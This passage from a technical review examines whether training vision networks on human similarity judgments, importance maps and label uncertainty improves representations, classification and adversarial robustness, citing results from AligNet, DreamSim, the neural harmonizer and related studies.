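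Pretraining mattered much more for some tasks than for others. A ViT-B trained from random weights using only the AligNet triplets did almost as well as the pretrained students on THINGS, Entity-13 and Entity-30, and slightly worse on the other two BREEDS benchmarks. But on one-shot ImageNet classification it reached only about 27%, compared with 56% for SigLIP ViT-B. A network can learn from the triplets how broad categories relate, but the triplets contain much less of the detail needed to tell a thousand classes apart.

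A network that has learned little beyond the teacher's similarity structure can do well on the BREEDS benchmarks, so they measure something close to what AligNet directly trains. The gains are still useful, since recognising an unfamiliar breed as a dog is a real problem, but they are weaker evidence that human-like structure makes a model robust in general. The researchers did not report how students of the unaligned teacher performed on BREEDS, so it is unknown how much of the gains came from aligning the teacher with human judgments.

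Finally, the team tested a simpler alternative, fine-tuning DINOv1 and SigLIP ViT-B students directly on the THINGS choices, with many settings for learning rate and regularization. In almost every case, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below that of the original model. None of the fine-tuned models agreed with people on THINGS as often as the AligNet version did, although the AligNet students had never trained on the THINGS images. The fine-tuned models overfit even with a strong penalty on the weights.

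Lampinen and Greff attribute AligNet's success to the diversity of its images, but another of the team's experiments complicates that explanation. When they varied the number of ImageNet photographs used to build the triplets, one-shot accuracy changed only slightly, and most of the benefit remained with a hundredth of the photographs. That is still about 12,800 images, seven times as many as in THINGS, so having fewer could cause problems. The number of triplets had a clearer effect, up to a point of diminishing returns, but THINGS already has 4.7 million choices.

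Direct fine-tuning differs from AligNet in other ways that could matter as much as its small number of images. Its triplets are random, and random triplets also gave worse results with ImageNet photographs. Its targets are single choices instead of probabilities. Training on the 1,854 THINGS images with the teacher's probabilities and cluster-based triplets would show whether the small number of images is the obstacle.

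## What changes when models are fine-tuned on judgments of layout, pose and colour?

THINGS has one image per object, so its odd-one-out choices show how people relate a lizard to a fish but not how they compare two pictures of lizards. In NIGHTS, all three images in a comparison show the same kind of subject, so people can't choose by category and have to judge by layout, pose, colour or the number of objects.

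Fu and colleagues checked whether the answers depended on how they asked the question. In a second experiment, they flashed images for half a second each and asked people whether a variation was identical to its reference. The similarity measures that best predicted people's choices on NIGHTS also best predicted which variations people mistook for the reference, so the two tasks seem to capture much the same sense of similarity.

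### The hinge loss

To train a model on these choices, Fu and colleagues minimised a hinge loss:

L = max(0, m − Δd · y), with Δd = d₀ − d₁

Here d₀ and d₁ are the cosine distances from the reference image to variation 0 and variation 1. The label y is +1 if people found variation 1 more similar to the reference and −1 if they chose variation 0. The margin m, set to 0.05, is how much closer to the reference the model must place the variation people chose than the other one.

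Suppose people chose variation 1, so y = +1. If the model's distances are d₀ = 0.40 and d₁ = 0.30, then Δd is 0.10 and the loss is max(0, 0.05 − 0.10) = 0. The model is right by more than the margin, so this triplet has no further effect on training. If the distances are swapped, Δd is −0.10 and the loss is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Training then moves variation 1 closer to the reference and variation 0 further away. If the model is right by only 0.02, which is less than the margin, the loss is still 0.03.

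The hinge loss falls to zero once the margin is reached, whereas the softmax loss used with single THINGS choices keeps falling as confidence in the chosen answer increases. Disagreement between people is also less of a problem, because NIGHTS keeps only triplets with unanimous answers.

NIGHTS has only 15,941 training triplets, far fewer than a ViT-B has weights. Fu and colleagues therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it:

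W′ = W + BA

For a 768 × 768 matrix W and the rank of 16 used here, B is 768 × 16 and A is 16 × 768. Together, B and A have 24,576 entries, compared with 589,824 in W. The team trained about 0.67% of each model's parameters this way and got better results than when it retrained all of them.

### DreamSim and earlier similarity metrics

The resulting metric, DreamSim, joins the vectors of three ViT-B models: DINO (called DINOv1 in earlier sections), CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The table shows how often each method agreed with people on the NIGHTS test triplets, where chance is 50%. The middle column gives results for a small network trained on top of the frozen vectors.

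| Metric or model | No training on NIGHTS | Small network on top | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, compares pixels | 57.1% | | |
| SSIM, compares small patches | 57.3% | | |
| LPIPS, learned from distorted patches | 70.7% | | |
| DISTS, compares structure and texture | 86.0% | | |
| MAE ViT-B, trained to fill in hidden patches | 82.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 83.1% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B | 87.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
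| DINO ViT-B | 90.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| The last three combined | 90.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% (DreamSim) |

LPIPS, the most widely used learned metric at the time, scored far below DINO, which had not been trained on human judgments. Fine-tuning the combined model removed more than half of its remaining disagreements with human judgments. The fine-tuned model's score of 96.2% is close to the average of 95.9% over five training runs. LoRA outperformed the small added network every time, perhaps because it can recover details of colour or layout that the original network discards before its final vector.

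Increasing model size helped much less than fine-tuning. The large CLIP model agreed with people on 81.8% of triplets, against 82.2% for the base-sized version with the most similar patch size. The large OpenCLIP model also scored lower than its base-sized counterpart, at 85.9% against 87.1%. MAE improved from 82.1% to 83.5% between its base and huge versions, while fine-tuning the base version added 8.4 points.

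DreamSim also worked on real photographs. People shown the images that five metrics retrieved for a query from ImageNet-R preferred DreamSim's 36.8% of the time and those of OpenCLIP, the runner-up, 28.7%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects chosen to differ from ImageNet, labelling each image by its nearest neighbours was 30.9% accurate with DreamSim and 22.5% with OpenCLIP. Some of this advantage may come from DreamSim's combination of three networks, since these tests compared it with single networks. Combining the networks had already helped a little on NIGHTS without any human data.

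DreamSim captures only judgments that people share. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) describes a way to adapt it to individuals by re-weighting its features for each of eight participants who had judged 100 images.

### Retrieval, counting and other tasks that improved

A good similarity metric may not be a good general-purpose representation. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* by fine-tuning DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP, SynCLR and the three-model combination on NIGHTS with the same loss and LoRA. All were base-sized. SynCLR had already been trained on generated images, so exposure to such images alone was unlikely to explain any gains it made.

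The next table compares the models before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. In retrieval, the model matches a customer's photograph of clothing to the same item among 21,438 shop images. In counting, the researchers estimated the number of simple solids in a picture from the most similar images, and the error is the average number of objects by which the estimate was wrong. For the other two tasks, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen vectors to locate a simple shape or name a pet's breed.

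| Model | Retrieval, first match correct | Counting error | Position | Pet breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 8.0% → 11.7% | 1.25 → 1.08 | 63.8% → 81.5% | 93.1% → 91.0% |
| DINOv2 | 6.0% → 9.0% | 1.18 → 0.84 | 59.7% → 79.2% | 95.9% → 89.7% |
| CLIP | 4.6% → 8.6% | 1.09 → 0.81 | 67.6% → 80.2% | 87.6% → 85.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.9% → 16.9% | 0.97 → 0.80 | 63.3% → 84.9% | 90.4% → 83.7% |
| SynCLR | 4.9% → 8.4% | 1.05 → 0.98 | 68.1% → 86.1% | 92.9% → 90.5% |
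| Combination | 13.5% → 23.4% | 1.10 → 0.83 | 72.5% → 91.8% | 94.4% → 91.9% |

Every model improved at retrieval. The fine-tuned version did better in 35 of 36 comparisons across three counting datasets and two error measures. Sundaram and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because the training data contain no counts. However, many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects, and people notice the difference.

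The counting gains depend on how the researchers read out the answer. When they trained a linear classifier to count the same kind of objects, five of the six models got worse after fine-tuning, and SynCLR fell from 90.9% to 81.7%. Sundaram and colleagues consider classification a poor test of counting because it treats an error of one the same as an error of five. Alternatively, fine-tuning may make number matter more in the distances between images without making the exact number easier to extract. For position, however, the linear classifiers improved by 13 to 22 points.

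The team also tested tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, then computes a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. The researchers averaged the patch vectors, joined the average to the whole-image vector, and applied the hinge loss to the result, so each human choice between two images also trained the patch vectors. They then froze the network and trained one linear layer to label each pixel (segmentation) or estimate its distance from the camera (depth).

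DINO improved on every segmentation measure. Its overlap score, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, rose from 0.342 to 0.391 on ADE20k, a dataset of everyday scenes. The score rose by between 0.006 and 0.016 on the other four datasets. DINOv2 improved on six of ten measures, but its overlap score fell on three of the five datasets, including a drop from 0.686 to 0.635 on Pascal VOC. Those three datasets were used in DINOv2's pretraining, so fine-tuning may have made the model less suited to images it already handled well.

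Depth estimation followed the same pattern. DINO improved on 17 of 18 measures and DINOv2 on 10. One test trained the linear layer on indoor photographs and evaluated it on a different dataset. DINO's error fell slightly, from 3.82 to 3.76, while DINOv2's rose from 3.46 to 3.72. The study describes these results as strong generalization, which fits DINO better than DINOv2.

Better retrieval can also help a second model. In a test of retrieval-augmented generation, Sundaram and colleagues used each vision model to find the three labelled images most similar to a query, then gave these examples and the query to OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text. On four datasets (house numbers, game scenes, retinal scans and the positions of simple shapes), OpenFlamingo classified images more accurately with examples retrieved by the fine-tuned models than with those retrieved by the originals.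 IDEFICS2, a newer image-text model with eight billion parameters, also did better with the fine-tuned models' examples. OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 were unchanged, so the gain came from better examples.

### Why recognising categories became harder

After fine-tuning, linear classifiers lost accuracy on ordinary photographs in 34 of 36 comparisons, across six datasets covering general objects, textures, flowers, pets and scenes. Most losses were a few percentage points, but losses of that size can be large relative to the original error. DINO's accuracy on flowers, for example, fell from 96.7% to 93.2%, which roughly doubled its error rate. Results on satellite and medical images mostly changed little, and five of the six models improved on photographs of house numbers.

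Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on judgments of overall appearance makes a model worse at separating similar-looking categories. Two flowers of different species may share a colour, shape and pose, and a model trained on NIGHTS learns to place such pictures close together. This is a good explanation for the drop in accuracy on flowers and pets, but a weaker one for the drops on scenes, textures and the 100 everyday categories of CIFAR-100.

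Ordinary forgetting may contribute to the drop in accuracy. Every NIGHTS triplet stays within one category, so the loss never penalises a model for confusing two categories. The training also lacked a term, like those in gLocal and AligNet, that keeps the model close to its original state. Lack of exposure is a less likely cause, because Fu and colleagues took their prompts from the category lists of datasets including ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Oxford Flowers and the scene collection SUN397. Accuracy fell on the last three even though NIGHTS contained generated pictures of their categories.

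Training length also affected clothing retrieval, which improved quickly at first but declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original model's level. At 16 triplets per step, 1,000 steps is little more than one pass through the 13,900 triplets. The main models trained for up to eight passes, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest validation loss on the judgments. The version that best predicts human choices may therefore not be the most useful for other tasks.

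### Whether any similarity data would do

To test whether a little extra training of any kind could explain the gains, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the procedure with 13,900 triplets from each of three other sources. The first, BAPPS, contains human choices between distorted copies of small image patches. The second was the set of human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. The third used ImageNet categories instead of human judgments. The researchers drew two photographs from one category and one from another, and labelled the two from the same category as more similar.

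Fine-tuning on NIGHTS gave the largest improvements in counting, clothing retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets made little difference to counting and retrieval, and THINGS made both worse overall. For classification, the models that weren't fine-tuned usually did best, and BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets often preserved accuracy better than NIGHTS did.

The team argues that each task needs information at a particular level of abstraction. Judgments of blur and noise are too low-level to teach a model about layout, while category triplets such as aeroplane, elephant and football are too abstract to teach it about pose. These triplets also add little because pretrained models already separate ImageNet categories well. The images in NIGHTS vary in style, pose, colour and number of objects, which retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation also depend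 on.

*Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gives some independent support for treating these levels as different. Models trained on BAPPS to predict human choices did almost as well on another low-level dataset as the best model trained directly on that dataset. On NIGHTS, they were several points behind the best model trained directly on NIGHTS, whichever vision network supplied the features.

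The comparison shows that the training procedure alone does not produce the gains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the human answers, because the four datasets also differ in their images. NIGHTS uses whole scenes and closely matched variations, whereas BAPPS uses small patches. Most THINGS triplets have only one person's answer, which makes them noisier. The poor result for THINGS applies only to direct fine-tuning on a small sample, since gLocal and AligNet obtained gains from the same source while doing more to preserve what the model had already learned.

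A closer control would keep the NIGHTS images but replace the human answers with those of an untuned model. The untuned three-model combination already agrees with people on 90.8% of the test triplets, so its answers would be nearly the same. If training on them gave most of the benefit, the images and the requirement for a clear margin would explain much of it, just as AligNet's teacher explained much of its few-shot gain. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Sundaram and colleagues report such an experiment.

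### Using human judgments before image-text training

In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with a CLIP model with random weights. They first trained its image encoder (a ViT-B) on the human judgments in NIGHTS for 32 passes, using the same hinge loss, and then trained the whole model on about 15 million captioned photographs. The first stage took about 3 GPU-hours and the second about 3,800. The baseline also started from random weights but had only the second stage.

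The researchers tested zero-shot classification, in which the model sees no labelled examples and picks the category whose name has a text vector closest to the image vector. The model whose training began with NIGHTS did better on 23 of 29 datasets, tied on one and did worse on five.

| Dataset | Random start | NIGHTS first |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.3% | 13.1% |
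| ImageNet-R | 10.3% | 15.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Oxford Flowers | 18.7% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 69.5% |
| STL-10, ten everyday categories | 58.6% | 73.2% |
| Caltech-101, objects | 47.9% | 44.7% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on six harder or altered variants of ImageNet, close to the 3.8-point gain on ImageNet. The model became somewhat better at recognition overall, with no clear sign of extra robustness to distribution shift. All the ImageNet accuracies are low, so it is unclear whether the advantage would persist in a much larger training run.

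Hu and colleagues also tried the usual order, fine-tuning the finished baseline on NIGHTS for eight passes. Agreement with the human choices reached 91%, but zero-shot accuracy fell to nearly random levels. When the model had to find the right caption for a photograph, its first choice was correct 1.3% of the time, down from 14.2%. The text encoder was frozen, so moving the image vectors broke their match with the text vectors. This result is compatible with the gains that Sundaram and colleagues found in CLIP, because their tests used only the image encoder. But a developer who needs both encoders cannot safely fine-tune one of them alone in this way.

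The comparison with a random start doesn't show whether the human answers caused the gains. The first stage gave the encoder about 60,000 images that the baseline never saw, and many showed categories from the test datasets. Hu and colleagues found the largest gains where the test categories overlapped with those in NIGHTS. They did not train on the same images with random or model-generated answers, which would separate the effect of the judgments from that of the images. They also report no repeated runs, although they note that changing the random seed can sometimes shift ImageNet accuracy by several points. Improvement on 23 datasets doesn't rule out an effect of the seed, because all 23 results come from the same pair of trained models.

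## What happens when a model is trained to rely on the image regions people use?

Importance maps record which parts of a photograph people use to recognize what it shows, such as a dog. Similarity judgments lack this information because they record only how people relate whole images to one another. Training on importance maps is meant to change which pixels a classifier depends on, rather than how it arranges images in its representation.

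### How Clicktionary and ClickMe collected the maps

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, describe Clicktionary, a game for two people. One player sees a photograph and the other sees a blank square. The first player drags the mouse over the photograph to uncover small patches for the partner, who types guesses. Once the first player starts, new patches keep appearing until the partner guesses correctly, and each must be close to the last. These rules stop players from scattering patches across the image or drawing hints. Pairs do better the fewer patches they need, so players have a reason to start with the most informative part. Averaging the patches over all pairs gives the importance map.

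Players largely agreed with one another. The average maps from two random halves of the players had a rank correlation of 0.88 in an experiment with 46 people and 0.79 in one with 14. The human maps had a correlation of only 0.03 with a gradient map from VGG16, an older network, and 0.33 with a map computed from the same network in another way.

*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the human guesser with a network, because matching pairs of players online was too slow for a large dataset. In the new game, ClickMe, the player sees an image with its category name and paints the parts that matter most for recognising the object. A round lasts at most seven seconds. In about eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps, or roughly 2.4 per image. They usually painted the faces of animals and the fronts or wheels of vehicles.

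The 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their rounds than in the first, with a success rate of 53.6% in both. This suggests they did not learn to paint whatever helps a network rather than a person. But single maps are noisy. Two players' maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images.

The team also checked whether the painted regions are enough for recognition. They briefly showed 120 people partly hidden pictures and asked whether each contained an animal. With regions chosen from ClickMe maps, people reached their best accuracy when only 6% of the pixels were visible. A second group, shown regions chosen from Salicon, needed the whole picture to reach its best accuracy. Salicon is a dataset that uses mouse movements to estimate where people look when they have no task. The ClickMe regions are therefore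 more useful for recognition than the regions people look at without a task, at least for telling animals from other objects.

### Better classifiers, less human-like maps

A network doesn't click on anything, so researchers compute its map from the gradient of its output:

g(x) = ∇ₓ f(x)

Here f(x) is the output for image x, and g(x) has one entry per pixel. If brightening a pixel in a dog's eye by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. If the same change to a pixel in the grass raises the score by 0.0001, the gradient there is 0.01, and that pixel is considered much less important.

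In their 2022 survey of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues compared these maps with ClickMe maps. DenseNet-121's maps agreed best with people's, at 38% of the agreement between people. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%. BagNet-33, which classifies from small patches and is 63% accurate, had the same agreement.

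The pattern held when the researchers shrank the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so pixel-level noise does not explain it. They also found it with Clicktionary maps and in their experiment on partly revealed images. The three results are not independent, because they came from the same networks and the experiment used Clicktionary maps to decide what to reveal. Networks also rank differently on the three measures. Among ordinary networks, agreement on ClickMe had a correlation of 0.77 with agreement on Clicktionary and 0.51 with agreement in the experiment. The correlation between Clicktionary and the experiment was 0.21 and was not statistically significant.

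Fel and colleagues suggest that recent networks may have surpassed people on ImageNet or, just as likely, may exploit shortcuts in the dataset. Differences in how architectures pass gradients back to the pixels could also contribute. Chang Ortega and colleagues used classifiers that take a compressed version of each image as input. They worried that gradients through the compression network would dominate the maps, so they measured importance in the compressed version instead.

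### From an attention module to the neural harmonizer

In the 2018 ClickMe study, Linsley and colleagues made an early attempt to train on the maps. They added an attention module to ResNet-50, with layers that strengthen or weaken features at each location, and trained it to match ClickMe maps while the network learned to classify. With about 329,000 training examples, using the maps raised accuracy from 46.1% to 50.7%. With all of ImageNet, where about 15% of the images had maps, the gain was smaller, from 72.7% to 73.8%.

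Two controls showed that the benefit depended on the detail in the maps and on the attention module. When the team replaced each map with a rectangle around the painted area, accuracy in the smaller experiment fell to 41.9%, below that of the network trained without maps. When they applied the maps to a ResNet-50 without the attention module, its agreement with people fell from 43.6% to 31.2%.

Fel and colleagues wanted a method that needed no special module. Their neural harmonizer trains the gradient map itself by minimising

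λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g(x)))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺ ‖ + CE(f(x), y) + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

The first term is the distance between the model's map g(x) and the human map h, summed over several resolutions. Pᵢ produces the map at resolution i, z normalises it, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. CE is the usual classification loss for the correct label y. The last term penalises large weights θ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms. An image without a ClickMe map contributes nothing to the first term.

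Normalisation is necessary because gradients and click frequencies have different units. For example, a map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so z turns the values into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. A map with 400 in place of 4 gives the same result. Without this step, a network could reduce the loss by scaling all its gradients up or down instead of relying on different regions. Setting the negative values to zero then limits the comparison to areas of above-average importance, where the human data are most trustworthy.

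Using several resolutions compensates for imprecise clicks. If players painted a dog's eye and the network's gradient peaks a few pixels away, the peaks don't overlap at full resolution, so the distance is about as large as if the network had relied on the grass. In a blurred, smaller copy, the nearby peaks merge and the distance shrinks, so the network can learn to use the right region without matching individual pixels.

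### Agreement and accuracy after harmonization

The researchers harmonized four networks using ClickMe maps from the ImageNet training set, then tested their agreement with people on other photographs. The vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, almost twice that of the best network in the survey, and its ImageNet accuracy was 4% higher. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNet-B0 agreed with people much more but was only marginally more accurate.

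It is less certain that the human maps caused the gains in accuracy. The unmodified networks used weights published by their developers, whereas Fel and colleagues trained the harmonized ones with their own settings. They checked that these settings, without the maps, reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet-50 and VGG16, but they report no such check for the vision transformer. They also did not train a network on shuffled maps, which would have shown whether any constraint on the gradients has the same effect.

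### Do gradient maps show what a model uses?

A gradient map can change without any change in the model's decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove this with a simple change to the category scores:

f̃ₖ(x) = fₖ(x) + c(x), so ∇f̃ₖ(x) = ∇fₖ(x) + ∇c(x)

Adding the same amount c(x) to the score fₖ of every category k doesn't change the probabilities. Scores of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat" give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 8 and 6. If c(x) depends on the brightness of one corner of the image, the gradient of the "dog" score marks that corner as important, even though it has no influence on the answer. In principle, a network could match human maps in the same way, by letting faces raise all its scores equally.

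Gradients of the probabilities don't have this weakness, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that similar losses can also have very different gradients. They trained an 18-layer ResNet so that its scores also reflected how likely an image was to occur. Its gradient maps became clearer and more informative, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. A more convincing map is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has improved.

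Fel and colleagues also mapped the vision transformer's attention by tracing its attention weights, which determine how much information each image patch receives from the others, through all its layers. Harmonization barely changed this map's correlation with ClickMe maps, which was 0.38 in the harmonized network and 0.39 in the ordinary one. They conclude that harmonization changes how the network turns visual information into a decision, rather than where it directs attention.

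Their animal-detection experiment with partly revealed images tested the networks' decisions directly. The ordinary vision transformer needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach the same share of its best accuracy. The harmonized one followed the human accuracy curve much more closely, though its training did not require this. Matching the maps had therefore changed the network's behaviour as well as its gradients. However, the images came from only ten categories, and the experiment always revealed the regions people had chosen, so it did not test how much a harmonized network can still recognise when those regions are hidden.

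Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, ran tests in both directions. They trained six networks with outlines of the object in each picture instead of click maps, using the loss

CE + λ(β − α)

where α is the average value of the model's map inside the outline and β the average outside it. They then blacked out pixels in the order of importance given by each model's map, and in a second test restored them in that order to a black image. If the map is accurate, the model's confidence in its answer should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second.

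The comparison models had learned from regions suggested by CLIP, and those regions matched the objects poorly. Compared with them, the models trained on outlines had 39% lower average confidence during removal and 35% higher average confidence during restoration. Their maps also did better than those of ordinary models. These results suggest that the maps had become more accurate guides to what the models used. But blacking out the object would hurt almost any good classifier, so a map that simply marks the object has an advantage in this test.

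### Whether the human regions cause the gains

In the same study, the networks trained on outlines were more accurate than those given ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations of network and dataset. The largest gains, about 12 points, came on a small set of breast ultrasound images. The networks trained on outlines were more accurate than the models trained on CLIP's suggestions in only nine of the 18 combinations. On pictures of pets, the CLIP-guided models' maps overlapped the animal by 3% to 5%, compared with 67% to 80% for the models trained on outlines. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of training on outlines is a better map rather than better performance.

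*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) tested two methods that train a model to answer questions about images using the regions people consider relevant. Replacing the human importance scores with random numbers gave similar accuracy, even when the numbers changed on every pass through the data. The gains seem to have come from regularization, since this training made it harder for the model to memorize its training answers. The rectangle control for ClickMe suggests that human detail did help there, so its value probably depends on the task and the method.

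Medical images offer a harder test, because a model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built such shortcuts into two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one source, and the test set reversed the pattern. In the second, the direction of the X-ray beam was linked to pneumonia in the same way. They tried several ways of making a model ignore everything outside a relevant region. For the heart, this region was a central circle, and for pneumonia, it was boxes around the disease.

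The test scores in the table use the same measure as the anomaly detection scores, so guessing yields 0.50. Map overlap is the overlap score used for segmentation, computed here between the gradient map and the relevant region.

| Training method | Heart, test score | Heart, map overlap | Pneumonia, test score | Pneumonia, map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
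| Penalise gradients outside the region | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Match representations with and without the background | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Train with a scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For pneumonia, the method with the best map did no better than guessing, and the method with the best test score had a slightly worse map than ordinary training. In artificial images where the shortcut was a box in one corner, methods with better maps also generalized better. A map can expose a shortcut in a separate part of the image, but it helps much less if the shortcut also affects the relevant region, as a difference in contrast between hospitals might. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets and extreme shifts, so the link between maps and generalization may be stronger elsewhere.

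Closely related methods also give different results on different tasks. In *Divisive Decisions* (2025), models learned from human annotations how their maps for two possible answers should differ. This raised the score for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 with ordinary training on human maps to 0.651 (on the same scale as the X-ray scores), but it did not help on the other generalization tasks.

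Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, included a control that the harmonizer study lacked. Knights fine-tuned only the attention weights of a ViT-B on Salicon maps, and trained a second copy on the same maps paired with the wrong photographs. The correctly paired maps produced closer agreement with people on all five measures, so the match between map and image mattered. But the shuffled maps accounted for about half of the model's small shift in attention towards people and animals.

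Accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on the damaged images of ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, partly because the loss penalized moving the final image vector away from its original value and the classifier applied to it was frozen. The result shows that a network's attention map can become more human-like while its answers hardly change, the reverse of what happened in the harmonized transformer.

The same approach failed on a ResNet-50, whose maps became less human-like and whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes this to the lack of separate attention weights in convolutional networks. Yet the harmonizer improved both agreement and accuracy in a ResNet-50, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation. Knights trained only the last block of the network and used a different kind of map, either of which could have contributed to the failure.

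## Does training on human judgments protect a model against deliberate attacks?

Stated exactly, attack robustness at a limit ε is the share of test images x for which

the answer on x + δ is correct for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Researchers search for a harmful perturbation δ instead of trying every possible one, so they can miss some that would fool the model. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

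A search can also fail because the gradient is flat or noisy, even though harmful alterations exist nearby. Because of this problem, called gradient masking, many researchers use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs only the model's outputs. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to run AutoAttack on a group of networks, including seven with a first stage built to simulate V1. It could not run on these seven because they alter or mask gradients. Earlier research had found such networks more robust than ordinary ones, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests overestimated their robustness.

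### Why human judgments need not help

AligNet's gains on ImageNet-A do not settle the matter, because that set measures shift robustness. What matters for attacks is how far a small change can move the representation f(x):

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖

The smallest L that makes this true for all images and alterations is the network's Lipschitz constant. If this constant is large, an invisible change may move an image past its neighbours in the representation.

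Training on similarity judgments does not directly limit L. The judgments compare ordinary images, which differ from one another far more than an attacked image differs from its original, and the loss depends only on the vectors the network assigns to those ordinary images. Two networks could agree on the vector for every one of the 1,854 THINGS images and still respond very differently to faint noise. Adversarial training, by contrast, includes the altered image x + δ in its loss.

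Qian and colleagues describe attacks as a sign of local misalignment, and in their monkey data, correcting that misalignment did not improve the global match with the brain. Training on human judgments has the opposite problem because it corrects the global arrangement but not small neighbourhoods. It could still help against attacks indirectly if it led a model to rely on features that only a large change can remove.

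### Training on human label uncertainty

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the proportion of people who chose each label for an image. They asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 × 32 pixels, into its ten classes, and collected about 51 judgments per image. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10H. If 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog, the training target is 60% cat and 40% dog, instead of 100% cat.

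For the attack tests, the team fine-tuned eight pretrained networks on the same images with either the original labels or the human ones. This comparison separates the effect of the human data from that of the extra training. The first attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the classification loss, as in the earlier description of adversarial training. With a limit of 4 brightness steps out of 255, average accuracy under attack was about 21% with the original labels and 25% with human labels. Accuracy rose for five networks, fell for two and stayed the same for one.

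The average loss fell much more, from about 5.7 to 2.8. These losses correspond to giving the correct class a probability of about 0.3% and 6%, respectively. With ten classes, both usually mean a wrong answer. The human labels mainly made the networks less confident in their mistakes.

Under projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack, networks trained on the original labels kept 0% accuracy and those trained on human labels kept 1%. The loss rose more slowly in the networks trained on human labels and then levelled off, which Peterson and colleagues take to mean that these networks require more effort to attack. But an attacker who only needs a wrong answer would still succeed 99% of the time. The adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested kept 42% to 62% accuracy at the same limit, with 1,000 classes to choose from. The image sizes and attacks differ,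 but not by enough to explain the gap.

The same labels did improve robustness to distribution shift. Networks trained from scratch on them reached 51.4% accuracy on a set of related ImageNet categories, such as zebras for the class "horse", compared with 49.4% for networks trained on ordinary labels. On CIFAR-10 images, the gain was one percentage point.

The effects are small partly because most of the images are easy. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of them an uncertainty score below 0.1, so their human labels are nearly the same as the original ones. A more ambiguous set of images would give the networks more to learn from but would still contain no altered copies.

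### Attacks on harmonized models

The neural harmonizer, which trains a model's gradient map to match the regions people use, is more closely connected to attacks. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by searching for the smallest change to each photograph, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that altered a network's answer. They compared 14 harmonized networks with 283 others and four adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50.

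The average alteration needed to fool a harmonized ResNet-50 was 14.69, about 61% of the 23.95 needed for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized network was also 14% more accurate on ImageNet. This is the best result for any directly aligned classifier discussed here, but the attack took only three steps, and a longer search might have found smaller alterations.

The researchers compared their attack with a much slower, stronger one on 100 networks and 100 images. The networks ranked similarly under both attacks, with a correlation of 0.71. This supports the broad comparison between networks but does not show that the harmonizer's gain would be as large under the stronger attack. Gradient masking is a particular concern because the harmonizer changes the gradients that the attack follows.

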